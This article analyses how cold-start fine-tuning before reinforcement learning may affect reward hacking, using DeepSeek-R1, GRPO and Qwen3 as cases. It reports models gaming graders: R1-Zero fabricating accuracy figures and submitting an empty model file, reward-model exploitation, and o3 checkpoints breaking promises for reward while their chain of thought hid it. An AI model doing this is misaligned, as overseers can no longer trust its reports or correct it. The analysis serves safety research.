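# Cold-start supervised fine-tuning before reasoning reinforcement learning, and its effect on grader gaming

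## What a cold start is and how it could affect grader gaming

A cold start is a stage in training a reasoning language model in which developers fine-tune the model on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the term for the first stage in training DeepSeek-R1, and the developers of the Qwen3 and Kimi models used similar stages. These developers said they wanted readable reasoning, stable training and a better experience for users. The survey *Deep Research* (2025), which covers AI agents that search and write reports, also uses the term for a warm-up before reinforcement learning. The examples usually come from a stronger model or from the model's own earlier outputs, because expert-written ones cost too much to collect at scale.

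Grader gaming means getting a high score by exploiting whatever assigns the score, without doing the task. Most researchers call it reward hacking. A cold start could plausibly make it more or less common.

### Base models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training begins with a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. It has only learned to continue text, though that text may have taught it a good deal about reasoning. DeepSeek's supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes its base model's pretraining data as plain web pages and e-books, and says those pages included a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. So a model that goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, "without a cold start", may still have seen many worked solutions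 written in the style of an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example outputs. For a prompt $x$ and an example output made of the tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token of the example after the prompt and the tokens before it. A token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the sum, so it raises the probability of each token in the example. It does this whether the example solves the problem or cheats, because nothing in the loss depends on the answer being right. Quality control has to happen earlier, when developers choose the examples. A common way is rejection sampling: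 they sample many outputs and keep only those that pass a check. In a cold start the examples include a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer.

Outcome reinforcement learning (outcome RL) replaces the examples with the model's own attempts. The model writes a complete output, called a rollout, and a grader assigns a reward based on the result, such as a correct answer or passed tests, rather than on the steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both SFT and RL as following the gradient of the log probability of some outputs, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the outputs come from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in RL the outputs come from the model itself and the coefficient depends on the reward. SFT can therefore raise the probability of an output that the model would never have written on its own, which RL cannot do directly.

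### Kinds of grader

A grader can be a fixed rule, a test suite, a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which answers people or judges prefer) or a language model acting as judge. DeepSeek used all four in its pipeline. A rule compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the reference answer and gave 1 or 0. Hidden test cases checked submitted programs. Reward models scored open-ended requests, which have no reference answer, and an existing chat model, DeepSeek-V3, judged some candidate examples for a later round of fine-tuning.

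These graders fail in different ways. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, points out that flattery has no effect on a program that checks whether tests pass. A learned reward model is only an approximation, and training can find its errors. DeepSeek gave much the same reason in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) for keeping neural reward models out of its training on mathematics, code and logic.

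Graders that are programs can also be gamed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the counterpart to R1 that DeepSeek trained without a cold start, had to build and evaluate a small machine-learning model. R1-Zero read the checker's code and inferred that the checker never loaded the finished model. It then wrote made-up accuracy figures into the report and saved an empty file in place of the model. The submission passed every automated check.

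### How GRPO turns scores into training

The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. One round goes like this:

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ outputs to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. The grader scores each output, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Each output gets an advantage, its reward minus the group mean $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

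$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

4. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from moving an output's probability, and a penalty (the KL term, with weight $\beta$) discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model.

In the outcome version, every token of an output gets the same advantage. If a rollout contains a page of legitimate algebra and then a line that overwrites the test file, a pass credits both equally, along with anything the model wrote in its chain of thought about how the checker works.

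When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantage depends on nothing but the share $p$ of the group that passed. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for an output that passes and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for one that fails. In a group of 16 this gives:

| Outputs that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
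| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 9 | 0.88 | −1.13 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

If all 16 outputs pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the grader's scores on that question.

### Why the starting model matters

A positive advantage can only attach to an output that the model actually wrote, so reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already samples. Mroueh makes this exact for an idealised GRPO that finds the best possible distribution for each question:

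$$\pi_{\text{new}}(o \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)\, e^{w(r)/\beta}$$

Here $o$ is an output to question $q$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $w(r)$ is a weight that is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. The new probability of an output is its old probability times a factor that depends only on whether it passed, so an output with zero probability stays at zero, and two passing outputs keep the same odds relative to each other. If honest solutions to a question start out forty times as common as an exploit, they stay forty times as common. If the model has no honest solution, the exploit gets all the probability on passing outputs.

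In real training, all questions share one set of parameters, so a habit that is rewarded on one can spread to others. Researchers disagree about how far RL can take a model beyond its starting point. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, counted a problem as solvable if at least one of $k$ samples was correct. RL-trained models solved more problems at $k=1$, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at $k=128$. *DeepSeekMath* had similarly reported that RL improved the majority answer among many samples but not the chance that at least one was right. By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a non-trivial fraction of the problems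 a base model failed in all of 256 samples became solvable during RL. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that RL mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

The dispute has limited bearing on gaming, because an exploit that nobody observed in the starting model can still turn up during training. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can easily fail 256 times in a row, and a long training run draws far more than a thousand samples. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, meaning SFT on a stronger model's outputs, does add reasoning patterns that the student lacked. Presumably it can add exploits too.

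### A worked example with groups of 16

Suppose a model finds a certain exploit with probability 0.01% per rollout, independently. The chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains the exploit at least once is $1 - 0.9999^{16}$, or about 0.16%. If earlier training has raised the rate to 1.2%, the chance becomes $1 - 0.988^{16}$, or about 17.6%.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step, so the rarer exploit would appear in one group roughly every 20 steps and the more common one in five or six groups every step. These rates are illustrative and were not measured on any DeepSeek model. Over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, even the rarer exploit would appear about 530 times, so a low starting rate delays the exploit but does not rule it out.

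How strongly the update reinforces the exploit depends on how many other outputs in the group pass. If the exploit is the only output that passes, its advantage is about 3.9, and the update strongly reinforces it without reinforcing any honest solution. If eight honest outputs also pass, the exploit's advantage drops to about 0.9, and each honest solution has the same advantage. Seeding an exploit therefore matters most on problems that the model cannot solve.

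The 1.2% here is how often the model cheats when sampled. There is no reason to expect it to match contamination, the share of SFT examples in which the demonstrated solution games the grader. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on arithmetic-and-coding examples with about 1.2% contamination, and the models still cheated at a rate near zero when RL began. That average may hide variation between problems. The teacher model that wrote the examples occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, so a student may well learn to cheat mainly on problems where it is stuck, which is where GRPO would reward cheating most.

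### Four things a cold start could do

**A cold start could teach an exploit.** In the worked example, some demonstrations cheat, SFT raises their probability along with the rest, and RL finds the exploit sooner. Rejection sampling does not help if the filter is the same flawed grader. Khalifa and colleagues kept every example that passed the tests, including the cheating ones.

**The cold start could teach a style that graders reward.** DeepSeek rewrote its cold-start reasoning in a conversational first person because users found that more engaging, and acknowledged that the style may win unwarranted trust. A reward model or a language-model judge might also score such prose higher, but style does not affect a rule that compares two numbers. GRPO scores each output relative to the others in its group, so RL can amplify the style only if some outputs have more of it than others. If the cold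 start makes all 16 outputs equally engaging, the effect cancels out of the advantage. A clear, friendly answer is often a better answer, so the style counts as gaming only when it raises the score without improving the work behind it.

**It could teach the model to reason about what someone wants.** For a later round of SFT, DeepSeek asked for reasoning that starts from the user's situation, including "unstated needs". This is mostly useful in an assistant, and DeepSeek reports that such traces made the model interpret requests more precisely. But a model trained to ask what the user really needs might, when graded, start asking what the grader really checks, and outcome RL would reinforce that reasoning whenever it led to a pass. Experiments are needed to show whether the habit carries over in this way.

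**It could make exploits earn less.** A cold start that raises the honest success rate moves the model down the table above, from the row where a lone exploit earns 3.87 towards rows where an exploit earns little and honest solutions are rewarded too. Some evidence fits this. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports reward hacking when RL started from scratch or from an early SFT checkpoint, with the reward climbing while the success rate stayed flat or low. The paper describes SFT as a safe starting point, since its base model followed instructions so poorly that almost every output scored badly. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks exploited more on harder variants, as one would expect if honest solutions displace exploits only while the model can still find those solutions. But a cold start does not automatically raise the honest success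 rate. DeepSeek argues that human-written solutions can hold a model back, because they often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn.

All four can happen in the same run. A cold start might teach one exploit on hard problems while making every exploit less attractive on easy ones, and the net effect would depend on how hard the RL problems are.

### Gaming as behaviour, pleasing the grader as motive

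A model can game a grader without knowing that a grader exists. If overwriting a test file has always been rewarded, the model may do it by reflex, much as it closes a bracket. By contrast, an evaluator-pleasing disposition is a general tendency to produce what an evaluator will approve of, rather than knowledge of one particular exploit. A model with this disposition may do nothing wrong as long as the grader rewards good work.

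*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies a closely related property called reward-seeking, which is the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that pursues the developers' intention act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so in those cases training does not penalise reward-seeking and counting exploits does not detect it.

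Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI get around this by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The researchers then give both copies a task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The researchers instil the belief through fine-tuning because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt, or recognise the setup as a test.

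Reading the chain of thought is a less reliable way to detect grader gaming. On evaluations designed to test for this behaviour, the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but mentioned it in only 30–32%.

The o3 result concerns the effect of more RL and is not direct evidence about cold starts, because Højmark and colleagues did not vary what the model had learned beforehand. Another of their experiments is more relevant because it links the behaviour to the motive. They compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version trained to cheat on tests. Switching the models' belief about what the grader preferred moved behaviour towards that preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. If that pattern holds more widely, a cold start that teaches a single exploit could also strengthen the general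 disposition to follow the grader's preferences, once RL has rewarded the exploit often enough.

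## DeepSeek-R1: two supervised stages and an exploited reward model

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed account of its training in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek developed R1's cold start and found a model exploiting a reward model in the same project, but it did not investigate whether the two were connected.

R1 is the last of five models derived from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are DeepSeek's names for the intermediate models it saved while developing R1.

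| Model | Starts from | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL with fixed rules as the grader |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero outputs (the cold start) |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL with fixed rules and a reward for keeping to one language |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on 804,745 examples, most of them sampled from Dev2 |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL with fixed rules, joined near the end by reward models |

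### Turning R1-Zero's outputs into examples

The cold-start examples came from R1-Zero, so its training shaped them. R1-Zero received rule-based rewards for giving a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer but didn't say how to reason, because DeepSeek wanted to see what RL would produce on its own.

DeepSeek also chose reasoning questions that a program could check. It left out mathematical proofs, and its 22,000 science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options. This format makes grading easy, but it also lets a model get answers right by guessing. A model that guesses blindly 16 times on a four-option question is right four times on average, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before those correct guesses.

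The January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that under this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek's later tables give 77.9%. The model also came to use words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" hardly occurred in early training and became common only after step 8,000. But the outputs were hard to read, because R1-Zero switched languages in the middle of a solution and gave only the final answer after its reasoning.

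The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how DeepSeek turned these outputs into a cold start. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning prompts and sampled several R1-Zero outputs for each at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. It kept outputs with a correct final answer and a readable form. For mathematics, it used a symbolic algebra library to check whether two expressions were equal, and it applied further rules to remove repetition and mixed languages.

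DeepSeek-V3 then translated the reasoning in the remaining traces into the language of the question and wrote a clean solution to follow it. Its instructions were to keep the solution faithful to the reasoning and add no new steps. To give the traces a conversational tone, annotators first converted some of them into a natural, human style. A language model imitated those versions on the rest, and people checked the results.

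DeepSeek collected 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. These competition sites do not publish their tests, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs, including adversarial ones large enough to make slow solutions time out. DeepSeek discarded any test that a known correct submission failed, then selected from the rest those that exposed flaws in known wrong submissions. These tests should be harder to pass with a half-working program, although their strength depends on which wrong submissions DeepSeek had.

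These filters check the final answer, the format and the language, but not whether the reasoning led to the answer. A lucky guess with a plausible derivation could therefore get through unless a human checker noticed. The outputs were also rewritten, so Dev1 learned from a polished version of what R1-Zero wrote while reaching the answer, rather than from the original text.

### Two accounts of the motive

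DeepSeek's explanation of the cold start changed between the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, DeepSeek first argued that RL on a base model goes through an unstable early phase, which fine-tuning on a small amount of long reasoning would help to avoid. It then listed two advantages over R1-Zero: readability and "potential", meaning that examples designed with human judgement had led to better performance.

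In the supplement, DeepSeek calls its motive for the cold start "primarily product-driven", citing the appeal of first-person reasoning to users rather than repeating the point about instability. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". Alongside its admission about unwarranted trust, DeepSeek says that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects heuristics its engineers designed.

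Peer review may explain some of the change. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to reviewers by toning down its anthropomorphic descriptions and clarifying technical details. The preprint had highlighted an "aha moment" in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero stopped to recheck its algebra. The two accounts of the motive are compatible, and outsiders can't easily tell which consideration mattered more when DeepSeek built the pipeline.

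The product motive has more bearing on grader gaming than the wish for a stable start. DeepSeek chose a style partly for its effect on the people who would judge the product, and it acknowledges that some of that effect is unearned. This falls well short of teaching a model to deceive its grader, but it means the examples were selected for appeal before any reward model was used.

### Language mixing returned during reinforcement learning

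DeepSeek trained Dev1 with much the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero to produce Dev2. DeepSeek had filtered mixed languages out of the cold-start examples, but the model's reasoning still often mixed languages during RL. To reduce this, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward directly to the accuracy reward. The language-consistency reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language.

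DeepSeek tested its language consistency reward on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which used the same cold-start data as R1, according to the supplement. Without the reward, language consistency declined steadily over about 5,000 steps. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower.

This test is the closest DeepSeek comes to measuring whether a habit taught by SFT survives RL. The model started out keeping to one language but gradually lost the habit when the reward ignored it. Keeping to one language slightly lowered coding performance, which suggests that mixing languages may have helped a little with getting the right answer. An exploit taught by the cold start, however, would raise the score by definition, so RL would tend to preserve and spread it. The test covers one 7-billion-parameter model and one trait,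 so it is only weak evidence about R1 itself.

DeepSeek's language reward also shows how GRPO can turn a minor preference into a strong one. On questions that the model has mastered, every output gets the same accuracy reward, so style alone can determine the update. If all 16 outputs to a question are correct, but 15 keep entirely to one language and the last has a consistency of 0.90, the last gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 15 right ones. A consistency of 0.99 would also give −3.87, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the gap.

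### Scores at each stage

The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* adds a table of results for all five models. Two of the benchmarks use a language model as judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports how often the judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline's, corrected for length, and ArenaHard does something similar on difficult user requests. IF-Eval checks whether answers follow explicit formatting instructions. The remaining rows cover mathematics and programming.

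| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

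Between R1-Zero and Dev1, the AlpacaEval score doubles and ArenaHard rises by 23.4 points, while AIME drops by 18.9. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cold start, because R1-Zero is the base model plus 10,400 steps of RL, while Dev1 is the base model plus a short SFT stage and no RL. DeepSeek attributes the weaker reasoning to the small size of the cold-start dataset. But the AIME drop may reflect the missing RL, since Dev1 had only thousands of examples from which to learn what R1-Zero learned over its whole run.

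A cleaner estimate would compare Dev1 with V3-Base, but DeepSeek gives no V3-Base column. The next best comparison is between R1-Zero and Dev2, because both went through reasoning RL and only Dev2 had a cold start. Dev2 is 31.1 points ahead on AlpacaEval and 19.6 ahead on ArenaHard, but 3.9 behind on AIME. So most of the gain on the two judge-scored benchmarks remained after a round of RL that did not reward it. This comparison is also flawed, because Dev2 was trained with the language reward and R1-Zero was not, and because Dev2's cold-start data already drew on R1-Zero's training, so Dev2 had in effect learned from two rounds of RL.

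Much of the gain in judge scores may reflect better responses. DeepSeek showed the judges only the final summary, and R1-Zero's summaries held little more than an answer. Anyone would probably prefer a worked solution to a bare number, with good reason. The IF-Eval gain of 25.1 points also suggests a real improvement, because a program can check whether a response follows those instructions. High judge scores also don't require a reasoning cold start. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval, above Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

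The last step, from Dev3 to R1, introduced reward models into the training. It added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval, about as much as the step from R1-Zero to Dev1.

### The second supervised stage starts again from the base model

After Dev2 converged, DeepSeek used it to produce reasoning examples for a much larger SFT dataset. It sampled several responses per prompt and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in total. Where no rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 marked it correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. It added roughly 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning, such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's training.

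The sample counts and average lengths below come from the supplement. Multiplying them gives each domain's share of the tokens.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 5.9% |

For some non-reasoning prompts, DeepSeek had V3 write a chain of thought before the answer. DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and, most importantly, reasoning that starts from the user's situation and "unstated needs". Annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy. DeepSeek reports that the traces highlighted format constraints.

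In one published example, a user requests a short poem that ends on a given line about tentacles. The trace opens with the need to help the user. It also contains a plan for a twist that will give the last line impact, and a hope of leaving the reader with a lasting impression. A writer should consider the reader's reaction here, but the same skill would also help a model please a grader.

The published mathematics example contains very little of this. It works through a minimisation problem and reaches the answer, 12. It then raises the possibility of another solution and dismisses it because the question specifies a unique one. The remark does no harm, since the algebra had already ruled out other solutions. Still, using the question's wording as evidence is a test-taking tactic.

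Only the general examples follow the user-centred style, and they make up about 6% of the tokens. Simple queries such as "hello" have no chain of thought, so the share of tokens in that style is even smaller. A small share can matter when it covers a whole kind of request, because the model learns to reason this way whenever somebody asks for writing or advice. DeepSeek later scored responses to these requests with its helpfulness reward model.

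DeepSeek trained Dev3 from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than from Dev2, although it calls Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 "intermediate checkpoints" of R1. According to the supplement, both supervised stages fine-tuned that base model. The January 2025 preprint also reports that DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it for two epochs, or passes through the data, on the new examples. R1 therefore inherits no weights from Dev1 or Dev2, and the cold start could affect it only through text that Dev2 wrote.

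For a cheating habit in the cold start to reach R1, it would have to survive the first round of RL, show up in Dev2's samples and pass the correctness check. V3-Base would then have to learn it afresh from those samples. A tendency that Dev2 rarely displayed on these prompts would probably be lost. The original cold-start text also has little direct influence, because with batches of 128 examples, the large dataset takes about 6,300 updates per epoch, compared with about 40 for a cold start of 5,000 examples.

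However, the filter favours exploits on problems that Dev2 could not solve honestly, because only responses that exploited the check would pass it and be kept. If 1% of the code examples gamed their tests, the dataset would contain about 2,100 demonstrations of cheating. The 1% is illustrative, since DeepSeek reports no estimate of contamination. In this way, a filtered dataset could spread a habit that was rare in the original cold-start data.

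### The helpfulness reward model

The second round of RL turned Dev3 into R1 in 1,700 steps. Mathematics, code and logic tasks were still scored by rules throughout. Training included general requests, and the reward models that scored them, only in the last 400 steps.

To build the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers to the same request. It instructed V3 to write its own answer, compare both candidates with it, correct any mistakes, and consider whether each candidate was helpful, relevant and concise. V3 then chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first candidate being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better". DeepSeek repeated each comparison four times with the order of the answers shuffled, averaged the results and dropped pairs without a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers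 so that the reward model would not learn to score answers higher just for being long. DeepSeek then trained the reward model, a network with R1's architecture that outputs a score, on the remaining 66,000 pairs.

DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on responses labelled safe or unsafe, and applied it to the whole response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

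The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, so the first-person style of the reasoning had no direct effect on the score. This limits one of the worries about the cold start. But GRPO reinforces the whole output when the summary scores well, so it could still indirectly reinforce reasoning about what a reader would like.

DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the cold-start solutions, supplied much of the general SFT data and judged the pairs that trained the reward model. If its judgments tended to favour writing like its own, the supervised stages moved R1 towards answers that the reward model was likely to score well. That would mostly raise R1's score at the start of RL, since GRPO acts only on score differences within a group of answers to the same prompt.

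Those differences may be poor measures of quality. Once a model answers well every time, the remaining gaps in score may come largely from the reward model's errors, and rescaling gives them as much weight in the update as real gaps. DeepSeek also trained the reward model on texts of at most 8,192 tokens but set no length limit when using it to score answers, so longer answers would fall outside the range it was trained on.

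The shared judging instructions also make the benchmark results harder to interpret. DeepSeek took the format of V3's judging instructions from ArenaHard, one of the two benchmarks on which R1 gained most in this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmark and V3 judged the training pairs, but by much the same criteria. R1's rise from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard therefore partly measures how well it learned a known marking scheme.

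Human votes give some reassurance. On January 24, 2025, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers. That ranking used "style control", a statistical adjustment meant to separate substance from features such as length and formatting, so R1's appeal evidently did not depend on those features alone. Because DeepSeek gives no such ranking for Dev3, it is unknown how much of R1's standing with voters came from the reward model.

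### What DeepSeek recorded as reward hacking

DeepSeek reports reward hacking when it used the helpfulness reward model. The supplement plots one training run of roughly 700 steps, in which the reward climbs while the share of Codeforces problems that the model solves at the first attempt falls. The reward axis runs from 3 to 5 and the solve-rate axis from 0.28 to 0.36, so the decline is moderate in absolute terms. In the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek cites this run when it warns that more steps with preference rewards may lead to reward hacking.

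The plot is weaker evidence of gaming than the label suggests. Stronger evidence would be that people's ratings of answers to general requests stall or drop as the helpfulness reward rises. The plot instead shows the solve rate on Codeforces problems, which could also fall because training on general requests displaced some coding ability, even if the reward model worked as intended. DeepSeek includes no sample of the high-scoring answers, so a reader cannot see what the model had learned to do.

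DeepSeek's interpretation may well be right, since its engineers could read the outputs and reward models are known to fail in this way. But the plot does not show how much of the decline came from exploitation. It also does not show what role the supervised stages played, since DeepSeek does not say which model the run started from.

R1 did not follow the pattern. Its Codeforces rating rose to 2029, from 1746 at Dev3, while both judge-based scores jumped. Most of that stage used only rule-based graders, and the rule-based rewards for code probably kept supporting programming ability while the preference rewards were active. DeepSeek's main protection against exploitation of the reward model was to stop early.

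### A weak tie to the starting model

The GRPO objective contains a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. If the penalty were strong, a model that began RL with harmless habits would stay close to them, and one that began with bad habits would find them hard to lose. DeepSeek set its weight, the KL coefficient $\beta$, to 0.001. For an output with probability $\pi_\theta$ under the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference, the penalty is

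$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

The penalty's slope with respect to $\log \pi_\theta$ is $\beta\,(1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$, so its pull back toward the reference never exceeds 0.001, however much more probable an output becomes. When 15 of 16 outputs pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.26, the smallest for any pass in a mixed group of that size. At the start of an update, that advantage still pushes about 260 times as hard as the penalty's maximum pull. The penalty outweighs the advantages only when nearly all outputs score alike and the advantages vanish, and by then a working exploit would already dominate the outputs.

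DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. It explains that a model can drift far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero, so the model is no longer penalized for changes it has already learned. If DeepSeek counted the 400 steps from the start of the stage, it replaced the reference at steps 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600. The preference rewards began after step 1,300, when the reference would have been a model already trained with RL for 1,200 steps, not Dev3.

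DeepSeek also used a loose clipping rule. Clipping keeps the training objective from increasing further once an output's probability has risen by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. Values of $\varepsilon$ around 0.2 are common, but DeepSeek used 10, which allows an elevenfold rise. The lower limit, $1-\varepsilon$, was −9, which never applies because a probability ratio cannot be negative.

Under these settings, a cold start shapes what the model samples in the first groups, but after that little limits how far the grader's rewards can change the model's behavior.

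### The missing comparison

DeepSeek never trained a model against the helpfulness reward model without the supervised stages. It trained R1-Zero only with rule-based rewards, and used the reward models on R1 after SFT on 804,745 examples. It did not repeat the run in the reward-hacking plot from a different starting point. No two runs use the same grader but start from models with different prior training.

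Outside measurements provide little evidence about how a cold start affects exploitation. Thaman tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools and found exploits in 13.9% of R1-Zero's runs, the highest rate of any model, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. On harder variants of the tasks, the rates were 22.3% and 3.9%. R1-Zero had no supervised stage, so a model can become a frequent exploiter without one. However, R1 was not among the models tested, and Thaman calls the comparison with V3 observational because V3 went through a different post-training process.

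Outsiders could also search the examples for demonstrations of cheating, but they would need to know what the datasets contain. According to the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, DeepSeek explained how it generated synthetic data but did not fully disclose how it acquired the data used to train V3 into R1.

Cost probably isn't why the run is missing. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours for 10,400 steps, or roughly 9.7 GPU-hours per step. At that rate, 400 steps would take about 3,900 GPU-hours and cost about $7,800 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes, plus the cost of running the reward model.

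The run would be harder to design because R1-Zero's summaries contain little more than a final answer, so a reward model that reads only the summary would have almost nothing to score. The cold start taught the model to write the text that the helpfulness model later graded. A fair control would need SFT on ordinary answers without written-out reasoning, followed by the same 1,700 steps with the same graders. Researchers would then have people rate the answers from both runs to see which model's reward rose further above its real quality.

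## Qwen3 and later pipelines: what developers filter out before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek filtered R1's cold-start reasoning by answer, format and language. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team also removed responses that showed signs of guessing or whose reasoning did not match their answer. Both checks are relevant to grader gaming, although the team does not present them as a defence against it.

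Qwen3 is a family of open models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The models can answer in a thinking mode, with a chain of thought, or in a non-thinking mode, without one. The two flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through four stages after pretraining:

1. **Cold start:** SFT on long chains of thought for mathematics, code, logic and science.
2. **Reasoning RL:** GRPO on problems with checkable answers.
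3. **Thinking mode fusion:** more SFT, on a mixture of responses with and without reasoning.
4. **General RL:** training on more than 20 kinds of task, with rules and models as graders.

Each stage of Qwen3's training continued from the previous stage's weights, so a habit from the cold start could persist in the finished model's weights, which was not possible in R1.

### Filters on questions

The Qwen team paired every cold-start problem with a verified reference answer or test cases. It used an earlier chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to find questions that would be hard to verify, such as requests for general text and questions with several parts, and removed them. A checker that compares one final answer may accept a response that gets only the last part of a three-part question right, so removing multi-part questions prevents a model from getting credit for incomplete work in this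 way. The filter does not catch coding problems with weak tests, because they look easy to verify.

Qwen also dropped questions that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could answer correctly without a chain of thought. The team wanted to discourage guessing and keep problems that need reasoning. This filter should remove questions whose wording gives away the answer and questions whose answers the model has memorised. It works less well for multiple choice, because a model that guesses at random among four options is wrong 75% of the time on a single attempt, and the question then stays in.

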